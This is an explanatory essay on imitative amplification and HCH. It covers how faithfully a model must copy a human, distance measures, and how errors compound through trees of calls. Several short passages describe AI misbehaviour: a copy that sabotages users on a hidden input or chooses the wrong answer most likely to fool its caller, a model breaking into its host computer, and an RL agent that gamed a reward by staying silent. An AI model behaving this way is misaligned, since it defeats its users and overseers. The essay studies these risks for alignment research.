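# How faithfully a model must copy a human in recursive imitative amplification

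## What is imitative amplification, and where does imitation enter it?

Imitative amplification is a proposed method for training an AI model to answer questions that are too hard for any one person. A person works on a question with help from several copies of the model, each of which takes a smaller part. Developers then train the model to give the answer they reached together, but alone and in a single step. The improved model helps the person in the next cycle. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano developed the underlying idea in blog posts from about 2016. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) defined and analysed the version that relies on imitation.

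After many cycles, one answer from the model stands in for the work of an enormous tree of people consulting one another. The process uses a series of copies instead of assembling those people, and each copy may be slightly inaccurate. Whether that ruins the answer depends on how the errors combine and which parts of the person's work the copies get wrong.

### Why split questions at all

Training a model requires examples to copy or scores to raise. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where these can come from. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label an image or judge whether a car drives well. But no single person can properly design a transit system, or take in enough of someone else's design to judge it. Developers could wait for results, but evidence about a transit system's long-term health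 takes ten years to arrive. They could instead train on a substitute measure, such as the satisfaction that users report, but the model might then earn high ratings by manipulating the users.

The solution that Christiano and colleagues propose requires only that a person can split a question into parts, delegate them and combine the answers. Someone who can't say which of two transit designs is better may still know that the comparison depends on usefulness, cost and risk, and may have views on how to trade these off. The split needn't be efficient. If ten copies of a model working together do just 10% better than one copy alone, their joint answer is still worth learning from.

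Whether people can split most important problems this way is an open empirical question. Ought, a non-profit that studied it, described some hard cases in a 2018 talk, including a problem from halfway through a mathematics textbook, where a reader would normally rely on concepts built up over all the earlier chapters.

### A worked example

Let H stand for the person whose answers the model will imitate. Suppose a city publishes a 300-page report on free breakfasts in its schools, and someone asks H whether the report supports the claim that the breakfasts raised attendance. H has fifteen minutes, the limit Ought suggested for one piece of work. In that time H can write notes, ask subquestions and reply. A question can include a pointer to a long text, such as "chapter 4 of the breakfast report", so H doesn't have to copy the text out.

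Fifteen minutes is too short to read the report. It's long enough to read the contents list and decide what the claim depends on.

| Question that H receives | What H asks, and what comes back | What H then writes |
|---|---|---|
| Does the report support the claim? | Questions 1, 2 and 3 below: yes; yes; no | Yes: attendance rose, the breakfasts are the likely cause, and nothing later undercuts this |
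| 1. Did attendance rise in the schools that served breakfast? | Attendance the year before? 91%. The year after? 94%. Same way of counting absences? Yes | Yes, by three points |
| 2. Does the report rule out other causes? | How did the city pick the schools? By lottery. Attendance in the schools that lost? Flat at 91%. Any other scheme only in the winning schools? No | Yes |
| 3. Does any later part of the report undercut the finding? | Known gaps in the attendance data? Two schools sent incomplete records. Does the rise remain without those two? Yes. Any correction in an appendix? No | No |

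The nine small questions in the middle column each need only a page or a table, and H answers them without help. H asks one question at a time, so a question can depend on the previous answer. For example, H can ask about "those two" schools only after learning which they are. Each piece of work is isolated from the rest. When H writes the verdict in the top row, H has seen only the message that attendance rose by three points, not the 91% figure.

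That makes thirteen calls: one at the top, three below it and nine at the bottom. The branching, b, is the number of subquestions per call, here 3. The depth, d, is the number of levels of subquestions, here 2. The tree holds 1 + b + b² + … + bᵈ calls, so with the same branching and a depth of 10 it would hold 88,573. Engineers now run trees of model calls over long documents with no person to imitate; *Context As An External Variable* describes one such system working over texts of up to 11 million tokens in total.

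The breakfast report is invented, but Ought (2020) ran a similar experiment. It took 49 claims about film reviews by Roger Ebert, each with a small tree of subclaims and quotations, and had people judge one step each without seeing the others. A claim was rejected if any step was judged invalid. With cut-offs chosen afterwards to keep false acceptances rare, the combined judgments on the deeper trees rejected 24 of 25 false claims but accepted only 10 of 24 true ones. Experts who had read the whole review built the trees, so the experiment tested whether people can judge isolated steps, not whether they can find the right ones. The judges also disagreed widely about identical steps, which is a problem for imitation because a model that copies "the human" has to copy a particular person.

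### The training loop

The amplification of a model M, written Amp(M), is the procedure in which the human H answers a question with access to M. Distillation means training M to reproduce the output of this slower procedure in one call. Hubinger defines imitative amplification as continually training M to imitate Amp(M). Each improvement in M also improves Amp(M), so M has a new target to imitate and training continues.

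At the start, M outputs noise. In the first training round, H receives questions of every size, asks M for help, and ignores the nonsense it returns. H can't answer the big questions alone, but can answer "What was attendance the year before?" by looking at the table and writing "91%". M learns to answer questions of that size.

In the second round, H receives question 1, whether attendance rose. H asks the three small questions, which M now answers, and then writes "Yes, by three points". M learns to produce that answer directly, without anyone asking for the two figures. In the third round, H receives the full question and asks M questions 1, 2 and 3, each of which M answers in a single call. H then writes the verdict, which M also learns to produce.

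No training round runs all thirteen calls. Each training example requires one piece of H's work and three calls to M, but the final answer depends on thirteen human-style steps. One more level of depth would add 27 calls to the tree but only one round of training. *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller, 2019) compares the scheme to a recursive algorithm in which the easiest questions are the base case and H's way of splitting and recombining is the recursive step.

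The separate rounds make the explanation easier, but Christiano and colleagues ran the whole thing continuously. They also added a second model, H′ ("H prime"), to spare H's time. Four processes run side by side:

1. H answers sampled questions with M's help, while the system records every decision H makes.
2. H′ learns to predict those decisions.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with M's help, which yields a large stock of question-and-answer pairs.
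4. M learns from those pairs.

In the breakfast example, the record for the top question has eight entries: the question, three subquestions each followed by its answer, and the verdict. H wrote the three subquestions and the verdict, and H′ trains to output each of these four from the entries before it. M trains on much less of the record.

| | Input | Output it trains to produce |
|---|---|---|
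| H′ | The question, plus any subquestions and answers so far | The next subquestion, or the final answer |
| M | The question and the whole breakfast report | The final answer only |

H and H′ never have the whole report in front of them. M does.

### Two things to copy

So imitation enters the method twice, and the two jobs are quite different.

H′ copies H's single step, which takes a few minutes of work for each decision. H′ needs far less data than M because it learns only to split questions and combine answers. In the 2018 tests, which used algorithmic puzzles and a hand-written program in place of H, H′ needed tens of thousands of examples and M needed tens of millions. H's responses depend on the subanswers M returns, and these change as M improves, so H′ needs fresh examples throughout training.

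M copies only the input-output behavior of the whole amplified system. Christiano and colleagues expect that M's internal procedure will generally not mirror the tree. They count this as an advantage because solving a problem in pieces can be much less efficient than treating it as a whole. The drawback is that M's output contains no intermediate steps to compare with H's.

Ought's talk explains why running the full tree with H′ every time is impractical. If the number of steps grows exponentially with the difficulty of the question, automating even 90% of them leaves an exponential amount of human work, and automating all of them still leaves an exponential number of calls. The work becomes manageable only when a single call to M replaces a whole subtree.

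Imitative amplification can in principle do without H′, as it does in Hubinger's definition, where a real H sits inside every Amp(M) and only M imitates. Hubinger adds that M could stand in for H some of the time, for instance when M is confident, which reintroduces the copying of single steps. William_S (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework*, lists the two kinds of imitation as separate stages of the loop, first imitating the expert at every step and later imitating what the collaboration did.

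The distinction matters because the two kinds of error need different fixes. Suppose H′ has picked up most of H's habits but never asks about other causes. It will then be biased towards answering "yes" to claims like the one about breakfasts, and a perfect distillation will give M the same bias. Now suppose H′ asks exactly what H would ask, but M has learned a shortcut and answers "yes" whenever attendance figures go up. The wrong answers may look identical in both cases. More demonstrations from H would help in the first case but do little in the second, where M needs more varied pairs to learn from, or more capacity.

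### HCH, the limit of perfect copying

If M copied Amp(M) perfectly, so that M = Amp(M), M would answer any question as H would with M's help. Repeatedly expanding Amp(M) gives H consulting H, who consults H, and so on. Christiano calls this HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". For the breakfast question, HCH is thirteen instances of H with fifteen minutes each.

The equation alone doesn't determine M. If H forwarded every question unchanged and copied out the reply, any model would satisfy the equation. HCH gives a definite answer only when H's subquestions get smaller until H can answer them alone. The breakfast question reaches such subquestions after two levels, so with perfect copying M would match HCH on it after three rounds.

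Hubinger's condition is hard to meet because it calls for a perfect predictor over all possible inputs, which requires unlimited training data, model size and training time. A finite set of examples doesn't determine M's answers to other questions, and H's subquestions may well be among those. Christiano and colleagues therefore want training questions broad enough to cover every subquestion as well as the questions people care about. The model must be unlimited in size because a single call has to match a tree that grows exponentially with depth. Evans and colleagues note that this is not possible in general. For example, a small network can't learn to multiply large integers in one call, even from correct answers. With limited time, training stops before M has closed the remaining gap to a target that keeps changing.

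Imperfect distillation can still be useful. Evans and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, which compresses an exponentially large search through possible moves into one network. The network doesn't play perfect chess or Go, but it plays very well by human standards.

### Approval instead of imitation

M can also learn from Amp(M) without copying it. In approval-based amplification, M proposes an answer, H rates it with M's help, and training pushes M towards highly rated answers. For the breakfast question, M would submit a verdict with reasons, and H would spend the fifteen minutes judging them. People often recognise a good answer that they could not have produced, so M might learn to give better arguments than H would ever write, but it might also learn to give arguments that are merely convincing. Hubinger shows that the limit of this process is in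 general a tree in which humans alternate with models that maximise human approval, which is much harder to vouch for than HCH. Imitation and approval can overlap, however. William_S observed that an imitated H may search through many candidate answers and pick the one that rates highest, so copying that H is much the same as maximising approval. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that the scheme no longer sounded like imitation learning. Conversely, Hubinger notes that approval-based amplification might recover HCH if H rated each answer by its distance from what H would have done before seeing it.

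The two versions were distinguished late. Christiano described HCH in January 2016. The 2018 paper trained M by imitation, but suggested that many important applications would probably learn a reward function from Amp(M) instead. In a 2019 comment under William_S's post, Christiano wrote that reinforcement learning was the distillation method he usually mentioned. William_S called the two versions "Imitation-IA" and "RL-IA"; Hubinger's terms followed in 2020. The imitative version appealed to Hubinger because its limit is HCH, which consists entirely of humans. Developers can choose and instruct those humans, so there is some hope of reasoning about whether the whole tree is safe. That hope extends to a trained M only as far as M behaves like HCH.

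## What does it mean for a copy of a human to be close enough?

HCH assumes perfect copies, and a trained model will fall short of that, so we need a way to measure how closely it matches H. H may answer the same question differently on different days, changing the wording or, on a hard question, the verdict. Checking the model against a single answer is therefore not enough. A measure of fidelity instead compares P(x), the probability that H produces output x, with Q(x), the probability that the model does, across all possible outputs.

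### Ways to measure the gap

The simplest measure is the chance that H and the model, working separately, produce the same output, which is the sum of P(x)Q(x) over all outputs x. By this measure, an imperfect copy can score higher than a perfect one. If H answers "yes" 95% of the time and "no" 5%, a perfect copy agrees with H 90.5% of the time, while a model that always answers "yes" agrees 95% of the time. When the output is a paragraph of prose, even a perfect copy would almost never match H word for word.

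Total variation distance avoids that flaw. It is defined as TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|, the share of probability that would have to move to turn P into Q. It runs from 0 for a perfect copy to 1 for a copy with no outputs in common with H. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that this distance equals the largest amount by which the copy's average score could fall short of H's under any scoring rule from 0 to 1. If the distance is 0.01, the copy's average is within 0.01 of H's under every such rule. That is less reassuring if one bad answer in a hundred can do more harm than the other ninety-nine do good, because a rule limited to scores between 0 and 1 can't express that imbalance.

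The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)), measured in units called nats. Suppose P really is producing the outputs. The divergence is then the average amount of evidence an observer gains that the source is P rather than Q, as Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, explain. Swapping P and Q changes the result:

- KL(H‖model) is infinite if H sometimes does something the model never does.
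- KL(model‖H) is infinite if the model sometimes does something H never does.

A safety argument needs KL(model‖H) to be small, but ordinary training reduces KL(H‖model), because it rewards the model for giving high probability to what H did. The two can differ greatly. If a model acts exactly like H 99.9% of the time and otherwise does something H would never do, KL(H‖model) is about 0.001 but KL(model‖H) is infinite.

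Developers can also ask a judge, either a person or another model, to guess whether H or the copy produced an output. If both sources are equally likely, a judge who knows P and Q can guess correctly with probability ½ + ½TV. Real judges know less, so fooling one is weaker evidence that the copy matches H. AIhub's *A unifying game theoretic framework for imitation learning* (2021) describes several imitation methods as games against judges of differing power. Developers who have a simulator, or an expert they can question, can use stronger judges and get tighter limits on how much worse the copy performs than the expert. *Safe training procedures for human imitators* contrasts training against a judge with scoring the copy on the log probability it gave to the human's real answer.

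### The robot that can only stack slowly

All these measures have the same definition of a perfect copy, but they rank imperfect copies differently. Christiano's example in Arbital's *Against mimicry*, an essay from his blog on AI control, shows how badly the highest-ranked imperfect copy can turn out.

A person shows a robot how to stack blocks. In 95% of trials the person succeeds in about three seconds. In the other 5%, the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail in nearly the same way as the person. The table treats the robot's failures and the person's as identical and compares three things the robot might do.

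| Measure | Always fails | Stacks slowly 95%, fails 5% | Always stacks slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of same output | 5% | 0.25% | 0 |
| TV | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 |
| KL(robot‖human) | 3.0 nats | infinite | infinite |
| KL(human‖robot) | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| Ideal judge guesses correctly | 97.5% | 97.5% | 100% |

If the robot always fails, KL(robot‖human) has a single term, 1 × ln(1/0.05) = ln 20 ≈ 3.0. One slow success in a million trials would make it infinite, because the person never stacks slowly, so the formula would divide by zero. KL(human‖robot) is infinite whatever the robot does, because the person stacks quickly and the robot can't.

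Total variation distance is the same for the first two columns because it measures how far a robot trails the person under the worst possible scoring rule. For both robots, that rule is "did the tower stand within five seconds?", and each trails by 0.95. Under the rule people actually care about, "did the tower stand?", the robot that always fails still trails by 0.95, but the one that usually stacks slowly matches the person exactly.

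Christiano wrote that always failing is the "best" imitation by many natural definitions, including doing the same thing as the human, KL divergence, and difficulty of telling the two apart. In the table, this holds for doing the same thing, and for KL divergence in only one direction. For difficulty of telling the two apart, it depends on how the judge is scored. A judge who only has to guess the source does equally well against the first two robots. But an output gives an ideal judge slightly less information about its source when the robot always fails (0.59 nats, against 0.66), so a judge who reports probabilities would find that robot slightly harder to detect. The most useful robot, in the last column, ranks last or joint last in every row.

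*Adversarial Inverse Optimal Control* treats such mismatches as common in robotics, where human and robot bodies differ. A language model can type anything H can, but one call to M has to match the work of a whole tree. Suppose that H, with M's help, usually completes a long calculation but writes "I ran out of time" 5% of the time. A model that can't do the calculation can still copy that sentence.

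When a model can't copy a human exactly, the measure of closeness determines which errors it makes. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* gives a second case, in which a judge tries to tell a human player of a video game from a learning program. The human sometimes collects a star, which the program can't learn to do. The judge may decide that any player who collects a star is human. The program then trains to chase stars and scores very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score by other means.

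Christiano's solution, described in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, is for the human to still do the task, but try to do it in a way that the judge will mistake for the machine's. The block stacker would slow down to ten seconds, and the game player would leave the stars alone. But the machine then learns only what both of them can do in the same way. If the person can only walk and the robot can only crawl, the robot can't learn to move by this method.

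Arbital's *Selective similarity metrics for imitation* suggests another option, which is to score the copy on selected aspects of the human's behaviour. If the judge looked only at whether the tower stands, a copy that stacked slowly 95% of the time would count as perfect. But nothing then controls the aspects left out. One proposal is to match only the mean and variance of the numbers a person writes down, using a bell curve. If the person writes 0 half the time and 100 the other half, the matching curve centres on 50, and more than a third of the copy's answers fall between 25 and 75, a range the person never uses.

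### Would a better predictor avoid the problem?

One objection to the block example is that it describes a poor learner. Developers could instead train something close to an ideal Bayesian predictor of the human's next action. It would learn as much of the human's behavior as it could, and would fail like the robot only if it had too few examples or approximated the ideal badly.

The case for this is strong when its assumptions hold. A Bayesian predictor gives a starting weight to each policy (rule for choosing actions) on a list of candidates. After each human action, it multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that candidate gave to the action. Its prediction is the weighted average of the candidates' predictions. If H's true policy is on the list with starting weight w, then KL(H‖predictor), added up over the whole sequence of actions, can't exceed ln(1/w). If w is one in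 a million, the total is at most 13.8 nats, however long the sequence. Over 10,000 actions, that averages at most about 0.0014 nats per action.

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) proved that, with high probability, their imitator is never more likely than the human to choose a given action by itself. The bound is one-sided, in the direction that matters for safety. The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any leading candidate policy gives it, and uses the leftover probability to ask the human. In a toy example, it started with about half a million candidate policies and learned to pass on restaurant requirements for three fussy clients of a travel agency. It asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client left in any of 20 runs.

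Both guarantees require the human's policy to be on the list, and the block-stacking robot breaks that condition because it cannot stack quickly. The first time the person does so, every candidate's weight falls to zero. If developers patch this by giving every candidate a 0.1% chance of stacking quickly, KL(human‖robot) becomes finite. It is 6.36 nats for a robot that otherwise always fails and 6.51 for one that fails 5% of the time and otherwise stacks slowly. The failing robot still counts as the closer copy, because the person fails in one trial out of twenty but never stacks slowly.

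The objection is therefore stronger for some parts of imitative amplification than for others. A large model may well be able to represent the single steps that H′ copies, but not every tree that M has to compress. Rohatgi and colleagues found that when a learner can't represent its expert, training on log probability can pick a useless model even when a good one is available, for instance because the good one gives zero probability to something the expert occasionally does. A different estimator always comes within a constant factor of the best available model, but it is impractical to compute.

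A predictor can also go wrong when the human's policy is on the list. In an unfamiliar situation, it has to leave some probability on actions the human would never take, because it hasn't seen enough to rule them out. Cohen and colleagues tested whether an optimiser could exploit this in a language model, Mixtral. They trained an agent to play a teacher, rewarded it when a student's replies sounded positive, and capped its KL divergence from the original Mixtral at 10 or 20 nats per conversation. The agent learned to stay silent, because silence drew empty replies, which reliably scored 0.5. Ten nats corresponds roughly to behaviour that Mixtral would produce once in 22,000 conversations, and the researchers doubted that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep responding to a student with silence.

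The agent found this behaviour because it was looking for reward. A copy that only samples from its predictions would rarely show it. But as William_S pointed out, an imitated H may generate many candidate answers and keep the highest-rated one. That search could find the same gaps. Cohen and Hutter still argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction, but this is a much weaker requirement than giving H's answers.

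### What a perfect score guarantees

Hubinger's case for imitation starts with a model that copies perfectly. A loss function is the quantity that training tries to reduce. Hubinger calls one "outer aligned at optimum" if every model with the lowest possible loss is at least trying to do what people want. This definition rules out alignment errors but allows competence errors, which are honest mistakes. There is a good case that the loss for imitative amplification qualifies, because its optimum is HCH, which contains only people.

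The property is useful because many measures stop tracking what people want once a powerful system optimizes hard for them. If only aligned models can get the best possible score, reaching that score can't end in disaster. Hubinger grants that practical training never reaches it and that things can still go wrong on the way.

The definition doesn't rank imperfect models, which are the only kind anyone will train. In the block-stacking example, a perfect copy is harmless and useful, but by several of the measures, the closest policy the robot can carry out is to knock the tower over every time. A model with slightly lower loss isn't necessarily slightly safer, since the remaining loss may come from odd phrasing or from rare sabotage. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of Christiano's approach, argues that the kind of inexactness matters as well as the amount.

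A model can score perfectly on a loss that compares only answers and still differ from the human in other ways. Two models could give identical answers while one of them also broke into the computer running it. Hubinger therefore counts every channel through which a model affects the world as part of its output, but a training set of questions and answers doesn't record those channels.

### Close to something benign

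Christiano has a measure for imperfect models that doesn't ask how closely they resemble H. A policy is benign, roughly, if it never works against its users on any input. A model is "ε-close to a benign policy" if its total variation distance from some benign distribution over policies is at most ε. One can picture this as a mixture:

model = (1 − ε) × benign policy + ε × adversarial policy

With probability 1 − ε a well-meaning policy is in charge, and with probability ε an adversary is. Total variation distance limits the probability that the copy departs from the human, but not how harmful a departure can be, so a cautious worst-case analysis has to treat the departures as adversarial.

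By this standard, all three block-stacking robots are close enough. Each is harmless, so each has ε = 0, even though its total variation distance from the human is at least 0.95. A harmless model has ε = 0 even if it is useless, which is why Christiano also asks for a benign policy of similar capability.

The definition is very strict about inputs, however. Suppose M always gives the same answer to the same question, and answers every question honestly except one, on which it sabotages the user. No mixture of benign policies behaves like M on that question, so its ε is 1. Christiano treats such hidden bad inputs as a separate problem. The mixture describes random failures, and Christiano introduced it to ask whether several copies voting together could have a smaller ε than one copy.

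A training curve doesn't show ε directly, but if the benign policy is H's own, a low loss does give an upper limit, because total variation distance is at most the square root of half of KL(H‖model). For example, an average divergence of 0.0002 nats over questions like those in training guarantees an average distance of at most 0.01 on such questions. The true rate of harmful answers may be far lower, since harmless rewording also adds to the distance. If each call draws independently from the mixture, ε is the chance that the adversary answers a given call, and it can be used as the per-call error when one call's answer feeds into another.

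## How fast do small errors grow in a tree of calls?

Suppose a copy of H handles every call in the tree, with error ε per call. The risk to the final answer depends on the number of calls, how often a wrong subanswer spoils the answer above it, and whether ε stays constant, since a copy that asks odd questions may get worse answers than H would have got.

### When every call has to be right

The harshest assumption is that one error anywhere ruins the final answer. If each of the tree's N = 1 + b + … + bᵈ calls fails independently with probability ε, they all succeed with probability (1 − ε)ᴺ, which is close to e^(−εN) when ε is small.

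| Tree | Calls | Error-free runs at ε = 0.1% | ε needed for 99% error-free runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakfast question (b = 3, d = 2) | 13 | 98.7% | 8 in 10,000 |
| b = 2, d = 10 | 2,047 | 13% | 5 in a million |
| b = 3, d = 10 | 88,573 | practically none | 1 in 9 million |

The required ε is roughly 0.01/N, so each extra level in a two-way tree halves it. No training method is likely to copy a person that exactly, and deep trees would be unworkable if no other factor mattered.

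The AI researcher Yann LeCun is the best-known advocate of the same argument against language models that write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) states the formula's two assumptions, that steps fail independently and that the final answer is correct only if every step is. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) accepts the algebra but points out that the formula may not apply if later steps can repair earlier errors.

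Independence is not the worst case for the number of error-free runs. When most errors fall in a few runs, more of the other runs have none. The second assumption has the larger effect, and it is often false.

### When many wrong subanswers do no harm

Let eₖ be the chance that an answer is wrong when k levels of subquestions lie below it. At the bottom of the tree, e₀ = ε. Higher up, an answer can go wrong in two ways:

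- The copy's own step fails, with probability ε.
- One of the b subanswers is wrong, with probability eₖ₋₁ each, and makes the answer above it wrong, with probability α.

The chance that at least one of these happens is no more than the sum of their chances, so

eₖ ≤ ε + bα·eₖ₋₁.

Applying this d times gives e_d ≤ ε(1 + bα + (bα)² + … + (bα)ᵈ). If bα is below 1, the error stays under ε/(1 − bα) however deep the tree is. If bα is exactly 1, the bound is ε(d + 1), which grows linearly with depth. If bα is above 1, the bound grows geometrically. When α = 1, the sum equals N and the bound is εN, as in the harsh case.

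For b = 2 and ε = 0.1%, the bound on the error in the final answer is:

| α | bα | Depth 10 | Depth 20 | Any depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.20% | 0.20% | 0.20% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.46% | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.1% | 2.1% | no limit |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 3.2% | 22.5% | no limit |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 17% | over 100% | no limit |

A bound over 100% guarantees nothing, but it doesn't prove that the answer will be wrong either.

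Better copying therefore helps much more below the threshold than above it. Below it, a tenfold cut in ε cuts the final error bound tenfold at every depth. Above it, the same cut allows only about 13 more levels at bα = 1.2, or about three at bα = 2, before the error returns to its earlier size. Past that point, changing how H splits questions may help more than improving the copy.

A similar threshold appears in random Boolean networks, which biologists use to model gene regulation. Each unit is on or off and updates by a fixed rule from the states of a few other units. *Influence and Dynamic Behavior in Random Boolean Networks* (Seshadhri, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2011) calculates the chance that flipping one input alone flips a unit's output, and adds up these chances over all the unit's inputs. This total corresponds to bα. The paper proves that a small disturbance dies out if the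 average total is below 1 and spreads exponentially if it is above 1, at least over the early steps, while the network around each unit still looks like a tree. *Harmonic Analysis of Boolean Networks* (2011) gives the matching result for one step. If each input flips independently with probability ε, the output flips with probability at most ε times the total.

The rule matters as much as the number of inputs. For a randomly chosen rule, the total is half the number of inputs, so disturbances spread once there are more than two. For a simple majority of three, the total is 1.5. Both figures assume that inputs are on or off at random, which makes close votes common. Lopsided rules can stop disturbances from spreading. In simulations by Seshadhri and colleagues, disturbances died within two steps when every unit required a two-thirds majority to switch on, but spread when half the units had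 the opposite bias. A tree of questions should likewise be safer when the evidence on each question points heavily one way.

### What lowers the sensitivity

Splitting a claim into necessary conditions is riskiest when the claim is true, because a wrong answer on any condition then changes the verdict. In the breakfast tree, H answers "yes" only if all three conditions hold. All three do, so at the top of the tree α is close to 1 and bα is close to 3. If two of the conditions had failed, one wrong subanswer would have left the verdict at "no".

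An error matters less one level down. If a copy misreads 91% as 90%, the answer to question 1 changes from "yes, by three points" to "yes, by four points", but it is still yes. H could also lower α at the top by asking for separate lines of evidence, such as teachers' reports or results from another city, and weighing them together. The simplest form of redundancy is to ask several copies the same question and take a majority vote.

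Checking subanswers also helps. The experiments by Christiano and colleagues included a puzzle about finding the shortest route through a network. The program that played H asked for the first stop on the route and could reject the subanswer if that stop wasn't next to the starting point. It could also reply "?" when subanswers were inconsistent or inconclusive, which turns some wrong answers into reported failures.

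Another of their puzzles lacks such protection. A permutation is a rule that rearranges a list of items. To find where an item ends up after 32 rearrangements, the program used one call to find its position after 16, then a second call to find where an item in *that* position would be after 16 more. A permutation never sends two items to the same place, so an error in the first subanswer spoils the result unless a second error happens to cancel it. Here b = 2 and α is practically 1. Christiano and colleagues found that the amplified system was slightly less accurate at each depth than M was one level down. The training still worked, but the largest problems needed only about five halvings.

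Isolating calls from each other limits one way errors spread. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) points out that when a subtask returns only its answer, mistakes in its discarded working can't mislead the other subtasks or the caller. In a single long chain of reasoning, those mistakes remain visible to later steps. Isolation protects the caller only if the answer is correct despite the mistake, and it also removes working that the caller could have checked.

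#### Errors that arrive together

The bound on eₖ doesn't require independent errors, but α has to reflect errors as they actually occur. Three lines of evidence offer little protection if the same blind spot corrupts all three, which is a serious worry here because every call goes to a copy of the same model.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) defines a quantity that allows for this. The paper studies debate, a related method in which one AI breaks a claim into subclaims and another assigns them probabilities. A way of combining subanswers is "ρ-stable" if, whenever each subanswer is wrong with probability at most ε, the combined answer is wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors are correlated. In the recursion, ρ replaces bα.

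Their example is a drug that two-thirds of published studies find effective. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If errors were independent and rare, that would almost never happen in a large literature. But suppose that 4% of the time, a random quarter of the favourable studies is wrong at once. Each favourable study then has only a 1% chance of being wrong, but the majority flips 4% of the time, so ρ = 4.

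Redundancy cannot bring ρ below 1 if the answer depends on the subanswers at all, because some combination of wrong subanswers must be able to flip the answer. If errors always occur in that combination, they pass up the tree undiminished. To guarantee that error stays bounded at any depth, we therefore need evidence about how errors are correlated, as well as a low ε.

The guarantee that Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove for debate gets harder to meet as depth grows if ρ is above 1, because the share of questions on which the method's conditions may fail shrinks by a factor of ρ with every level. With ρ = 4 and a depth of 10, guaranteeing 95% correct answers allows failures on only about 2 questions in a billion. Their protocol rejects arguments that are too unstable to trust, but a tree of imitated humans has no such rule unless H applies one.

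An adversarial copy can raise α further, because it could choose the wrong answer most likely to fool its caller instead of arriving at an arbitrary one by honest mistake.

### Odd questions and unfamiliar states

So far we have treated ε as a fixed number. Developers would normally estimate it from H's records, but copies of H ask the questions in the tree.

In question 2 of the breakfast example, H asks how the city picked the schools. H′ might instead ask whether they were "good schools". M may never have trained on such a question and may reply with exam results. H′ would then have a transcript unlike any that H produced, so its next question might be even odder. The first error makes others more likely, both later in the same piece of work and in the calls below it.

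Machine learning researchers use the term "distribution shift" for this mismatch between training cases and the cases a system later meets. Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, is exposed to this shift because it trains only on records of an expert at work. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that a copy's extra cost can grow with the square of the task's length. If the copy errs with probability ε in situations the *expert* reaches, and each step costs at most 1, its extra cost over T steps can be as high as T²ε.

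The square arises because there are T chances to make the first slip, and each can spoil up to T later steps. With 100 steps and ε = 0.1%, the copy would make 0.1 mistakes per run on average if each slip affected only its own step. If the first slip ruined every later step, it would make about 4.9, compared with the theorem's upper bound of 10.

#### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

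The standard remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. It works in a loop:

1. Record the expert at work and train a first copy.
2. Let the copy act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new copy, and repeat.

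The copy thus learns how the expert recovers from situations that the expert would never have got into. Ross and colleagues proved that the extra cost then grows roughly as uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If recovering from a slip takes three steps, u is 3 and the extra cost in the 100-step example is about 0.3, compared with the earlier ceiling of 10. If a slip is irreversible, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears. This bound also uses a different ε, the error of the best available copy on the situations collected during training, which may be harder than the expert's own. In tests on a kart-racing game and Super Mario Bros., DAgger did better than earlier methods.

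Amplification already includes part of this remedy, because H works with the current M and H's records show how H reacts to M's strange subanswers. But H asks all the subquestions in those records, so they don't show what H would do halfway through a transcript that H′ had started badly. To cover such cases, developers would have to interrupt H′ and ask H for the next step, which takes H's time.

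The remedy is easier to apply to M, because H′ can run M's "expert", the amplified system, as often as the available compute allows. Developers can add the subquestions that H′ actually asks to M's training set. Christiano and colleagues could cover every subquestion for their puzzles from the start, but they left the harder job of covering realistic subquestions to the system's designer.

### When does plain imitation avoid the growth?

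For over a decade, the T² result suggested that behaviour cloning was unsuited to long tasks. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that much of the problem came from how researchers measured and trained the copy. The older analysis used the average error per step, whereas language models are usually trained on log probability (the "log loss"). Summing the log loss over every step in a record is equivalent to fitting the probability of the entire record at once.

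For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the argument has three steps:

1. Until their first disagreement, the copy and the expert are in exactly the same situations. The chance that they ever disagree is therefore the same whichever of them is acting.
2. Log-loss training on n complete records pushes that chance down at a rate of about ln|Π|/n, where |Π| is the number of policies the model could have learned. The length of the task doesn't appear.
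3. The copy's expected loss is at most the chance of any disagreement times R, the largest amount at stake in one run.

With a million candidate policies and 10,000 records, the bound puts the expected loss below 1.4% of R with 95% confidence, whether each record has ten steps or ten thousand. Longer tasks give the model more chances to make mistakes, but each record also contains more evidence about the expert.

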